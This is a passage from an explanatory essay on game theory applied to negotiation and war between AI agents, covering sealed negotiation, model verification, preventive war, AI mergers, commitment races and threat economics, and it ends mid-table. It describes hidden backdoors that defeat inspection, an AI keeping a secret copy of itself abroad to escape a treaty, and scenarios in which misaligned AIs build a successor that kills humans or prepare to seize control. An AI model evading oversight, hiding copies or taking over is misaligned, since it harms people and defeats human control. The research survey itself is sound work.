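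They also show that conditional disclosure can work with programs like those in the arming game, which run one another but, with a small probability, cooperate without checking. A program that cheats can gain only slightly from this. If the probability is 1 per cent and the highest possible payoff is 100, it gains at most about 2.

### Negotiating in a sealed environment

The programs must still read each other's code without revealing the secrets. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest that each AI place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies could inspect each other's full code but report only what the two sides' devices had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. Dafoe's sealed negotiation uses the same idea.

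*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models a deal between an inventor and an investor. The investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but once the investor has seen it, nothing stops them from using it for free. The inventor keeps quiet, and both lose. To avoid this, each sends an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that keeps what happens inside it secret even from the machine's owner. If the agents agree, the investor gets the idea and the inventor gets the money. Otherwise the environment deletes everything. An invention worth 100 with investment and 40 without it would then sell for 70, which leaves both sides 30 better off.

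Such hardware can fail, and somebody may have a motive to make it fail. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among machines from several providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each theft attempt has a probability p of detection and a detected provider pays a penalty C, a secret is safe only if its value is no more than

kC × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

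With a penalty of 10 and a 50 per cent chance of detection, one provider can safely hold a secret worth up to 10, while a scheme that takes three colluders to break can protect one worth up to 210. That may be enough for a business idea, but war plans could be worth more to a rival government than any penalty a chip maker would face. The chip maker may also answer to one of the two governments.

The AI inside also has to recognise that it can speak freely. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten language models that acted for an inventor. In 2,000 runs, another model scored how much of the invention each reply gave away, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything). The average was 0.30 when the agent was told that its environment was not secure, and 0.45 when it was told, without proof, that the environment was secure. A passed security check raised the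 average only slightly, to 0.47, but a failed one cut it to 0.09.

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check. A passed check raised disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but lowered it from 0.57 to 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, models that could negotiate in sealed sessions formed fewer and weaker alliances than models that could not. The inventor experiment used simulated security checks and treated disclosure as a sign of trust, although an agent might hold back for other reasons. Better training might fix this, but until it does, agents could still withhold information they need to share, even inside a secure box that works perfectly.

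### What can a rival verify?

If A gives B a copy of its AI to test, B needs to know that A will use the same AI in the real negotiation. B could check this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without revealing the secret that makes it true. *NanoZK* (2026) applies the method to language models. A developer publishes a digital fingerprint of a model's weights and can then attach a proof to each output that those weights produced it, without revealing the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses such proofs for claims about a model's training and its score on a declared test.

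*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (April 2026) judged that producing these proofs still took too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters, and proposed running audits inside trusted hardware instead. But rival states may not trust the same hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects mutual confidence in existing chips to be hard to achieve. It considers a data centre that both sides trust, where they could rerun a small part of a model's training to check the developer's record of it, and estimates that such a centre is one to six years away.

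States may find it easier to check each other's compliance with rules on AI development. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that they could verify many such agreements without speculative advances in technology, even under pessimistic assumptions. But in bargaining over the strait, B needs to know how much A's model would sacrifice to win, and B can verify which model A is running without learning that.

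Clifton suggests that how willing a very complex AI, or a civilisation of them, is to fight may depend on too many factors for a short summary to capture. The only way to find out might be to run costly simulations of what it would do in many different crises. Even then, the other side might not be able to tell whether the information it received was genuine.

A backdoor makes this worse. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that a well-hidden one could completely reverse the meaning of whatever an inspector read from an AI's internal workings. A full record of training may not rule one out either because, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns, it may be impossible to show that only one training history could have produced a given set of weights. States may also have a defensive reason to install backdoors. In the same interview, Rob Wiblin imagined the United States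 building one into its military models so that they would misbehave if another country stole them. Dafoe replied that this would also give potential thieves a reason to get better at finding backdoors, which might make inspection more reliable in the long run.

If AI goals vary more than human ones, as Dafoe expects they might, A faces a wider range of possible opponents and has more reason to gamble. If war might cost B either 0 or 40 instead of 10 or 30, A's safe demand falls from 70 to 60 and its bold demand rises from 90 to 100. The bold demand then has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of a high-cost B is above one fifth, whereas before it had to be above one half.

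Capable AIs might eventually solve these problems by designing successors that rivals can inspect, but Clifton worries about the period before that. If a transparent successor takes a long time to build, an AI that stops to build one could fall behind a rival that doesn't. Both might therefore stay opaque while already able to start a war.

### War between AIs and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to conflict between AI systems and humanity. He considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically and have roughly human-level power. He argues that such systems and humanity would be unusually likely to disagree about who would win a war.

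Much of his case concerns how hard it is to measure an AI's strength. Benchmark scores don't translate into chances of victory. A war might be decided by control of computer networks rather than territory, and the two sides would have no earlier wars with each other to learn from. AI systems are hard to interpret and can behave unpredictably in new situations. They also run on different hardware from human brains and act at different speeds.

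Goldstein recognises that two sides can agree about a contest that is hard to predict. If A and B both give A a 60 per cent chance of winning, they can find a deal however unsure they are of the figure. He therefore adds reasons to expect humans and AIs to disagree about their chances. They may analyse the same evidence differently. Humans may be overconfident because they think of AIs as docile tools. Since nobody knows much about what AIs can do, a bluff may also be more effective than usual.

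The measurement problems largely remain when two AIs face each other. A's government may know how its ships have performed in past wars, but neither side can look up how one AI commander performs against another. Bluffing also remains a problem, but human contempt for machines does not, and neither does the gap in speed if both sides delegate equally. Two AIs trained in similar ways on similar data may reason more alike than a human and an AI would. If so, Harsanyi's argument implies that they should find it easier to agree on the odds once they have shared their evidence.

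Goldstein's remedies include realistic war games, better measures of AI capabilities and more research on interpretability. A and B could run war games together in a sealed environment and base a settlement on the results. But an AI with a secret military advantage would have reason not to reveal it in the war game, because its rival might learn how to counter it.

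## Could AIs make promises of peace that hold as power shifts?

Suppose the AIs of A and B know exactly how strong each side is and how much each would lose in a war. A and B could still fight if the balance of power was about to change. The side growing stronger would have to promise not to exploit its strength later, and the other side might have no reason to believe it. When a declining state starts a war for this reason, political scientists call it a preventive war.

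### Fighting before the odds get worse

Suppose the strait brings in 100 this year and 100 next year. A war costs each side 10, and the winner keeps all the revenue from then on. A would win a war this year with probability 0.8, but next year B's new fleet enters service and A's chance falls to 0.3.

If A attacks now, it gets 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 on average, and B gets 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. To prevent this, B can let A have all of this year's revenue and promise A a share of next year's. But next year B could get 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 on average by fighting, so it will insist on at least 60, leaving A with at most 40. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 40 = 140 to A, which is less than the 150 it expects from attacking, so A attacks.

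| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| War this year, on average | 150 | 30 | 180 |
| Best peace that A can believe in (100 now, 40 next year) | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Deal that both prefer to war (100 now, 60 next year) | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Both sides would gain if B could bind itself to hand over 60 next year. But A knows that when the time came, B would do better by fighting than by keeping only 40. Neither side has lied or miscalculated, so a cleverer AI on either side would only see more clearly that B was going to break the treaty.

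B also cannot easily buy peace with other money. Suppose it offers A an extra 15 from its treasury. If B pays at once, A can take the money and attack anyway. If B waits until A's advantage has passed, it no longer has a reason to pay.

### How large must the shift be?

Smaller changes in power need not lead to war. If A's chance fell only to 0.5, B could get just 40 by fighting next year. A could then count on 60, and peace would be worth up to 160 to it.

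Powell shows more generally that bargaining fails if the rising side's payoff from war is about to grow by more than a war now would waste, leaving aside any discount for delay. In the example, B's payoff from war grows by 30, from 30 to 60, while war wastes only 20.

He also considers states that will share a prize indefinitely and care about the future almost as much as the present. Let d be the fraction of the prize that war destroys and Δ the increase in the rising side's chance of winning. The declining side attacks if

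Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, a shift of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If it destroys a twentieth, a shift of about 5 points is enough. If it destroys more than half, no shift is large enough, because a shift cannot be more than 100 points.

Powell thinks this explains some wars better than private information does. After a few years of civil war, both sides usually know a good deal about each other, but many of these wars last much longer. In 1939 Britain was becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted, which made it less willing to settle. A few days before the war, the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. Two AIs that shared all their information might likewise learn that at least one of them had good reason to fight.

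Sometimes the disputed thing is itself a source of power, as the Golan Heights were in 1967. If A gives B a fort overlooking the strait, B can use it to demand more next year. Fearon showed that this need not cause a war as long as each concession only slightly changes the odds of winning one. Giving up a single fort or mountain pass might change those odds all at once, but Powell calculates that the change would have to be large to guarantee war. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the threshold is again 25 percentage points.

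States may also fight because peace is expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war, even though he apparently expected deterrence to work. Suppose the strait yields 100 a year for ten years, the states divide it 60–40, and each must spend 15 a year on arms to stop the other from attacking. Armed peace is then worth 450 to A and 250 to B. If they fought instead, A would win with probability 0.6, each side would lose 100 in the war, and the winner would take the whole strait and no longer need to arm. War is then worth 500 to A and 300 to B, so both prefer it to armed peace. They would do even better if they both disarmed and kept 600 and 400, but each would have to trust the other not to rearm.

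### The advantage of striking first

Power can also shift within a single crisis. In the original dispute, the strait is a single prize worth 100, war costs each side 10, and A wins with probability 0.6. Suppose striking first raises either side's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. A can expect 0.75 × 100 − 10 = 65 from attacking first, and B can expect 0.55 × 100 − 10 = 45. A settlement would have to give them at least 110 in total to keep both from attacking, but the strait is worth only 100.

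Both sides would still prefer some deals to the war they end up with. If A attacks first, it gets 65 and B gets only 15, so a 75–25 split would leave each of them 10 better off. But B could accept the split, then launch a surprise attack and get 45 instead of 25. Powell argues that a state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival a chance to strike first, and so gives up some of its power to that rival. With these costs of war, no split is safe once striking first is worth more than 10 points. If an AI could disable its rival's forces in seconds, even a short pause to negotiate might be dangerous.

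### The loser of a lottery

Clifton's two countries could settle their dispute over the holy site by drawing lots only if the loser would accept the result. The cryptographer Wei Dai gives an example of why the weaker side might refuse to take part. Suppose A has a 0.9 chance of winning a war against B, and the war would cost each side $1 trillion. Rolling a ten-sided die could give each side the same odds as a war, for free. But if A loses the roll, it can attack anyway, so B's chance of defeat is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, compared with 0.9 if they go straight to war.

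B could instead surrender at the start and be compensated for giving up its one chance in ten. But once A had taken over, it could seize the compensation too.

### Would states fight over AI itself?

AI could cause a large, rapid shift in power. A state about to build AGI might promise never to use it against its rivals, but those rivals would have little reason to rely on that promise. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of a race between the United States and China, China is three months behind and fears that American AI could soon bring down its government. It offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but the United States refuses because it is winning.

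*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which such pressures might lead to war. It concludes that the probability is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The two-year example suggests a possible reason. The only state with AGI may be at the height of its power and expect to lose its advantage once others catch up, as A does when B's fleet enters service. A state trying to stop a rival from getting AGI first may have no such advantage to use.

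The danger depends on what leaders believe about AI. According to the newsletter Import AI, advisers who persuade leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may also give those leaders a motive to attack.

Fearon himself doubts that AGI would justify a preventive war between nuclear powers. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that a state with AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. It would need to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons in one strike or have a nearly perfect defence against them. A disarming strike against submarines, mobile launchers and decoys would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right without any realistic test. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear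 weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries.

Powell's condition leads to the same conclusion. A full nuclear war would destroy much more than half of what the two sides were fighting over, so no shift in the odds could make it worthwhile. But states can also fight limited wars, which destroy much less. Fearon accepts that the first state to make good military use of AGI might be able to seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power. The strait could be such territory.

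Fearon gives two further reasons for calm. Even if AI designs a much better weapon, a military still has to manufacture it, train troops to use it and get it through the bureaucracy, which would slow the shift in power and give rivals time to respond. AI could also help each side break into the other's computer systems, and both might be more reluctant to start a war if neither could be sure that its own forces would work as planned. Fearon is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike first. Karl Mueller, a fellow contributor, adds that leaders act on what they believe, so the fear of a disarming strike could lead to an attack even if no such strike is possible.

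A state can also avoid provoking a preventive war by choosing not to arm. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises his work with Alexandre Debs. They argue that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investment rather than economic growth. If rivals can see the investment perfectly, peace always prevails, because a state won't begin a project that it knows would provoke an attack. In the two-year example, B gets 30 if it builds the fleet and A attacks. If B doesn't build the fleet, any peaceful deal must still give it at least 30, so it gains nothing by building.

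AI projects are much harder to observe than fleets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, point out that civilian and military uses of AI are closely integrated and often work in the same way. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to examine a state's military and economic secrets. A state may also want AGI for its civilian benefits, which would make the state harder to deter from building it.

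Historical evidence is of limited use in judging these arguments. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that a proper test must measure how leaders expected power to change, and records of actual military strength do not show this.

Proposals for preventing such a war differ over whether threats would help. Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang have proposed that great powers enforce limits on AI development by threatening to attack one another's AI projects. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* instead recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A state would have less reason to fight to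 avoid coming second in the race if doing so harmed it less. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that growing shared dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, could also create conditions for cooperation.

### Building a successor together

A and B would have no reason to fight over the new fleet if B could bind itself to making next year's payment. The programs that cooperate after reading each other's code do not make B's promise binding by themselves, because B could replace its program once the fleet was ready.

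Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, proposed a more lasting solution, which is for the AIs to merge. Two companies can cooperate by trading or by merging. If they trade, they face transaction costs and miss some good deals because of private information. Merging avoids some of these costs, but the combined company has to keep watching employees who may put their own interests first. Two AIs could merge by building a third AI and handing over all their information and physical assets to it. They would design it to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, which are numerical scores of how good each outcome is for each of them. Since the new AI would pursue exactly what they had agreed on, nobody would have to keep watching it.

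Each AI would only have to check the new one while they were building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. In the dispute over the strait, the two AIs would hand over both fleets to their successor this year. Next year the successor would give 60 to A and 40 to B, and B could not go to war over the difference because B would no longer control any forces. Dafoe credits the researcher Carl Shulman with a version of this idea in which the jointly built AI enforces a treaty.

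The two sides need to choose the weights carefully, because the weights can differ from the shares of revenue that each side receives. Suppose each side values revenue in proportion to its amount, and the successor maximises 0.6 times A's revenue plus 0.4 times B's. It will give everything to A, because each unit it moves from B to A raises the total by 0.2. If the value of revenue instead rises with its square root, weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give A about 60 units out of 100. The two sides could avoid the problem by designing a successor that enforces a fixed division.

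An efficient successor might also have to change the weights over time. The AI researcher Andrew Critch showed that if two parties with different beliefs build a machine together, the best design gives increasing weight to the party whose beliefs predict events better. Each party in effect bets part of its share on its own forecasts. The loser will regret the merger, so it must not be able to undo it.

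Dai also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite their own goals. They could all adopt the same compromise goals, with a trusted third party checking that nobody cheated. But if groups of such minds kept combining until only two were left, there would be no third party. Two rival superpowers might lack one from the start.

In one ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese superintelligences reach a compromise and create a joint AI called Consensus-1. It kills nearly all humans, because neither of the AIs that designed it was aligned with people. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a later scenario developed with the AI Futures Project, three AIs, one loyal to the United States and two misaligned, build their own Consensus-1. They agree that the misaligned AIs will get 50 and 25 per cent of space and that the loyal one will look after the remaining 25 per cent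 for the United States and its allies. The misaligned AIs ask for and get more than their strength would justify, because the loyal AI cares more about avoiding a war that would kill people.

### Obstacles to a merger

A modern AI may not have a utility function that anyone could extract and combine with another AI's. Its goals may be spread through a neural network together with everything else it has learned. One critic has compared hoping that AIs will cooperate by reading each other's code to hoping that people will cooperate by studying each other's brain scans.

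Dai replied that the AIs would not need to write their goals as a formula. They could isolate the parts of each network that score outcomes and have the successor maximise a weighted average of the two scores, although they would probably still need to look inside the networks to choose the weights. If some AIs could not be taken apart this way, Dai expects they would lose out to others that were nearly as intelligent and could merge.

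This assumes that the ability to merge is a big competitive advantage. Another critic objected that evolution often rewards organisms that benefit from cooperation without contributing their share. Dai answered that the argument concerns only cooperation that some mechanism ensures is mutual. Nobody has yet built such a mechanism for AIs made of opaque neural networks.

Software can also escape punishment in ways that people can't. A person who breaks a contract has a body, which makes it hard to hide from the police, but an AI could hand over its fleet to the successor while keeping a secret copy of itself on computers abroad. Dai's more general reply to such doubts is that AI designers will be able to explore a much wider range of minds than evolution has produced, that some of those minds will be much better at cooperating than people are, and that designers will look for them because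 cooperation is beneficial. This is a reason to expect AIs to become better at making deals eventually, but it would not help A find B's secret copy. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, intelligence agencies have to search the world for undeclared computers and can only hope that these hold less than 5 per cent of all AI computing power.

Dai has also pointed out that merging conflicts with a common approach to AI safety, which is to make AIs corrigible, meaning that they let people shut them down or change how they work. A corrigible AI seems unable to merge with one that is not corrigible or that answers to different people. Suppose A and B both insist on an off switch for their joint successor. If B can use its switch alone, it will do so next year, when fighting is worth 60 to it and the treaty only 40. If both governments have to agree to a shutdown, the treaty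 holds, but if the AI controlling A's fleet malfunctions, A can't stop it without B's agreement.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a less drastic arrangement, in which each state would keep its own AI agents, and these would follow their principal's instructions unless doing so would break a designated treaty. Under a peace treaty, B's agents would refuse if B ordered them to attack next year. But A would need to know that B could not retrain or replace those agents, and that B had no forces that could fight without them.

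Finally, a successor takes time to build, and power may shift before it is ready. In *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips, and making enough chips that can run only Consensus-1 takes nearly a year. Until the new chips begin to arrive, governments enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cutting the fast connections between many of the remaining chips. The deal could collapse at any moment, and the two misaligned AIs stay ready to try to take over the world if it does. In the dispute over the strait, A's best chance of winning lasts only until B's fleet enters service. If the successor will not be ready by then, A has to decide whether to attack before anything can enforce the treaty.

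## Why could agents able to bind themselves still clash or carry out threats?

Suppose A and B overcome all these obstacles. Each knows how strong the other is and what a war would cost it, the balance of power is steady, and each AI can bind itself to a course of action in a way the other can check. They can still go to war if their AIs make incompatible commitments, which are binding demands that no single outcome can satisfy. The strait is worth 100, and both states prefer peace if A gets between 50 and 70. But if A's AI has bound itself to accept no less than 68 and B's AI no less than 48, no split can satisfy both, because the demands add up to 116.

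### Two assistants and three time slots

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) illustrates the problem with a small program game, the Scheduling Game. Two people want to meet and leave it to their AI assistants to agree on a time. Each assistant picks one of three slots, and the meeting happens only if both pick the same one. Each person has a favourite slot but would rather meet at any of the three than not meet.

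| What the assistants pick | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both pick Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both pick Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
| They pick different slots | 0 | 0 |

The second person might submit a stubborn program that always picks Slot 2, or a flexible one that picks Slot 1 if the other program's text is exactly "always Slot 1", and Slot 2 otherwise. With the flexible program, they get the slot they prefer if the other person is willing to yield, and still get a meeting if the other person will never yield.

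Let p be the probability that the first person assigns to the second person submitting the flexible program. If the first person submits "always Slot 1", they get 3 against the flexible program and nothing against the stubborn one, an average of 3p. If they submit anything else, both of the second person's programs pick Slot 2, so the first person gets at most 1. "Always Slot 1" is therefore the best choice whenever p is above one third. The same reasoning applies to the second person and "always Slot 2". If each thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the other will be flexible, each expects 2.4 from being stubborn. Both then submit stubborn programs, the assistants pick different slots, and both people get nothing, although even Slot 3 would have given them 1 each.

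Both people reasoned correctly given what they believed. The programs' ability to read each other did not help, because "always Slot 1" wins concessions by ignoring the other program.

The AIs in the strait example face the same choice. Suppose each can bind itself either to a hard demand or to a soft one that leaves the other side most of the gains from peace. If both choose the soft demand, they settle halfway between their two positions.

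| | B accepts 32 or more | B insists on 48 |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts 52 or more** | 60, 40 | 52, 48 |
| **A insists on 68** | 68, 32 | 50, 30 |

A gains 8 by insisting if B is soft and loses 2 if B is hard, so insisting is better for A whenever the chance that B is soft is above 20 per cent. The same holds for B. Two AIs that each thought the other was 30 per cent likely to be soft would both insist and go to war.

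Accurate beliefs about each other would help the two sides but would not remove the danger. In the game of Chicken, if each side yields at random two thirds of the time and correctly expects the other to do the same, they will still clash one time in nine.

DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, thinks optimists often overlook how bargaining problems differ from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Conditional commitments solve the Prisoner's Dilemma because both players would settle for the same cooperative outcome, whereas in a bargaining problem each side wants a different one. Greater capability should help AIs overcome natural obstacles, but in bargaining the obstacle is another AI that is also becoming more capable.

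### The commitment race

A and B could avoid incompatible demands if one waited to see the other's demand. But whoever waits gets the worse deal. If A knows that B has bound itself to insist on 48, A's best reply is to accept 52.

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this gives agents a reason to bind themselves as early as possible. His argument concerns agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences. He calls them "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and "cowards", because they give in to credible threats themselves. In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both do it at the same moment, they crash.

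An AI that works out what its rival will do before choosing its own demand has in effect moved second, even if the rival has not yet acted. An AI in a commitment race therefore has a reason to bind itself before it has learned much about its rivals, and perhaps before it has thought much about bargaining.

Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each resolve early on to punish anyone who tries to bully them. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

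The difference between the two standards can be tiny. Nash's solution is the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the dispute over the strait, both give 60–40. But suppose the law prevents any settlement from giving B more than 40. Nash's solution is still 60–40, which gives each side 10 more than war. The most A could gain is 20, while the most B could gain is now 10, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side two thirds of its maximum gain, which leaves A with 63.3 and B with 36.7. If A has bound itself to one standard and B to the other, they will fight a war that destroys 20 over a difference of 3.3.

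Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent agent might make such a reckless commitment. Agents would benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing sooner, so an AI might bind itself while it was still less wise than the people who built it. One objection is that an AI rash enough to fall for the argument for committing early would fall for many other bad ones, and so would never become dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it. He does not think disastrous commitments are the default outcome, and he is not certain that the problem is a big one, but he says the stakes justify much more thought.

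### Waiting periods and conditions

Rivals could try to slow the race down. A and B might agree that each demand becomes binding a month after its announcement, and that either side can withdraw its demand before then. When they see that their demands add up to 116, one of them can back down. But each would prefer that the other back down, so both may hold out until the last hour. The arrangement also fails if one side can secretly bind itself at once.

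Conditional commitments, which let an AI respond to what the other has committed to, don't necessarily prevent clashes. For example, B could bind itself to accept 40 if A has bound itself to accept 60, and to insist on more otherwise. But the Scheduling Game already allows any condition that a program can check, and the stubborn programs still clash. Flexible agents can even make the problem worse, because a stubborn agent can expect to gain more when more agents are flexible.

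Some researchers think an AI does not need to make early commitments. When a crisis came, it could do whatever a wiser version of its past self would have wanted to commit to, and disregard any later information that would weaken its bargaining position. Decision theorists call such an agent updateless. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent careless commitments, such as one made by an AI that had never considered its rival's standard of fairness. But the information such an AI would disregard includes its rival's demand. If both AIs disregard each other's demands, they are back in a game of Chicken.

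### Bargaining with someone who has a different idea of fairness

A different approach is to demand only a fair share and make sure that nobody profits by demanding more. Suppose B thinks a fair split gives A 60 and B 40, but A demands 68. Always accepting would give A a reason to be greedy, and always refusing would lead to war, so B could instead accept with a probability of 55 per cent. If A gets 50 from war, its average payoff from demanding 68 is 0.55 × 68 + 0.45 × 50 = 59.9, slightly less than the 60 it would get by asking for its fair share. If A understands B's policy, it will ask for 60, and the two will not fight.

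But an A that sincerely considers 68 fair, and has bound itself to demand it, will be at war with B 45 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's (2013) *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* proposed a less destructive rule, under which an agent accepts an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the bargain the agent considers fair.

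His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma played for four rounds. If both players cooperate throughout, each gets 12, and if neither ever does, each gets 8. Suppose you think 12 each is fair, but the other player thinks 11 for you and 13 for them is fair. If you accept their split, you give everyone a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favour themselves. But you can safely accept 10 for you and 11 for them, because the other player gets less than the 12 they would have had by agreeing with you, and so gains nothing from their different standard. They can safely accept it too, because you get less than the 11 they thought you deserved, and both of you still get more than 8.

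To reach such a deal, each player prepares a series of offers, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later offer is worse for both players and less fair to the one making it. The two series should meet unless one side's idea of fairness is very skewed.

In the dispute between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky standards, A and B could agree that A gets 59 and B gets 36. This wastes 5, whereas war would destroy 20. Each side gets slightly less than the other considers fair for it, which is 60 for A and 36.7 for B. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong suggested giving each side exactly those amounts, which would waste even less. A critic replied that each side's payoff would then not depend on its own idea of fairness, so it could shrink the other's share without losing anything itself, whether out of malice or to extract a concession. A small penalty for disagreement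 prevents this.

Yudkowsky's rule assumes that each agent already has some definition of a fair outcome. Finding one is difficult because there is no natural scale for comparing different agents' gains. *Cooperative Oracles* later generalized the rule mathematically, giving each agent a set of outcomes that it does not regard as exploitation.

The rule also works only if both sides adopt it, and one side may prefer not to. DiGiovanni imagines an aligned AI, Friendly, facing a misaligned one, Clippy, that expects Friendly to back down. Suppose A is in Clippy's position and B is in Friendly's. A plans to insist on 68 and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that B will give way. If a clash means war, A expects 0.9 × 68 + 0.1 × 50 = 66.2. If both sides have adopted Yudkowsky's rule, a clash gives A 59 instead of 50, but it is also less bad for B, so B may stand firm more often. If B gives way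 only half the time, A's average falls to 63.5, so A refuses to adopt the rule.

B could promise to be no bolder than it would have been if A had refused. A would then have to verify how B would have behaved in a situation that never arose, which may be harder than verifying an ordinary commitment. DiGiovanni and colleagues have studied programs that renegotiate after their first demands clash, partly to deal with such incentives.

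### Would capable AIs agree on what is fair?

DiGiovanni sees little reason to be confident that all sufficiently capable AIs will reach the same view of how to bargain. If they did, these problems wouldn't matter. But how well a bargaining method works depends on who else is bargaining, unlike a method for solving equations. An AI that has mostly dealt with agents that give in could learn to bargain differently from one that has mostly dealt with agents that fight back, even if both are very capable.

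People in different societies have learned to bargain differently. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, a paper from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, cites research in which Western university students offered an average of 42 to 48 per cent, while the averages in fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. The Center worries that AIs developed separately will differ in a similar way. Their expectations of one another might even depend on the random numbers that their training started from. If the AIs tried to agree on a common standard, each option would favour one of them, so they would face the same kind of bargaining problem again. The Center allows that many AIs may be reasonable enough to settle the matter by discussion, but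 sees no guarantee that training will produce such AIs.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, tested how different standards affect small learning agents. In their simplest bargaining game, two players repeatedly choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. Otherwise they get nothing. Three standards, all impartial between the players, favour different outcomes. Maximising the total favours B, which gives 5 rather than 4. Giving priority to whoever is worse off favours S. Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the payoffs, favours tossing a coin between the two, because the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a higher product than the payoffs from either fixed choice.

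In a more complicated game, a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. They can pick up some coins only by working together, which produces the largest total payoff but benefits one agent more. Either agent can pick up the other coins alone, so an agent that cares about equality will sometimes let the worse-off agent take one.

Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents with two methods known to produce cooperation. One accounts for how the other player learns. The other is a form of tit-for-tat that pursues a chosen standard and punishes departures from it. The researchers then compared agents trained together with agents trained separately. In two games with a single obvious way to cooperate, including the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they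 followed the same standard, and much worse if they followed different ones. In the coin game, the tit-for-tat agent sometimes mistook a partner with a different impartial standard for a cheat and punished it.

The researchers then gave agents a list of acceptable standards. If such an agent saw its partner following another standard on the list, it picked again from the list instead of punishing. Cooperation improved considerably even when only one of the two agents had a list, and in the simple game coordination failed only when they had no standard in common. But this flexibility also makes agents easier to exploit, because a flexible agent always ended up following the standard of a partner that accepted only one. For example, a player that would accept either B or S gets 1 instead of 2 if its partner will play only B.

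These agents were far smaller than modern AIs. They knew exactly how much their partners valued each outcome but could not talk to them, whereas modern AIs could discuss which standard to use. However, the trade-off between flexibility and exploitation does not depend on an agent's size. A modern AI that always gave way to an inflexible partner could also be exploited.

### The arithmetic of threats

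So far both sides have been arguing over how to share a gain. An agent that can bind itself can also threaten to destroy something unless the other side pays. Suppose A can irrevocably program its forces to spend 5 on an attack that costs B 50, unless B pays 20. Once B has refused, A gains nothing by attacking, so the threat is believable only because A has committed to it. If B believes it, B is better off paying 20 than losing 50.

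Now suppose that A could make this threat against many possible targets, and that a share r of them never pay, whatever the cost. A can't tell which they are. It gets 20 from each target that pays and loses 5 on each that refuses, so its average profit is

20(1 − r) − 5r = 20 − 25r.

This is positive as long as r is below 0.8. Each refusal destroys 55 in total, 50 for the target and 5 for A.

| Share of targets that never pay | A's average profit per threat | Threats carried out per 100 possible targets | Total destroyed |
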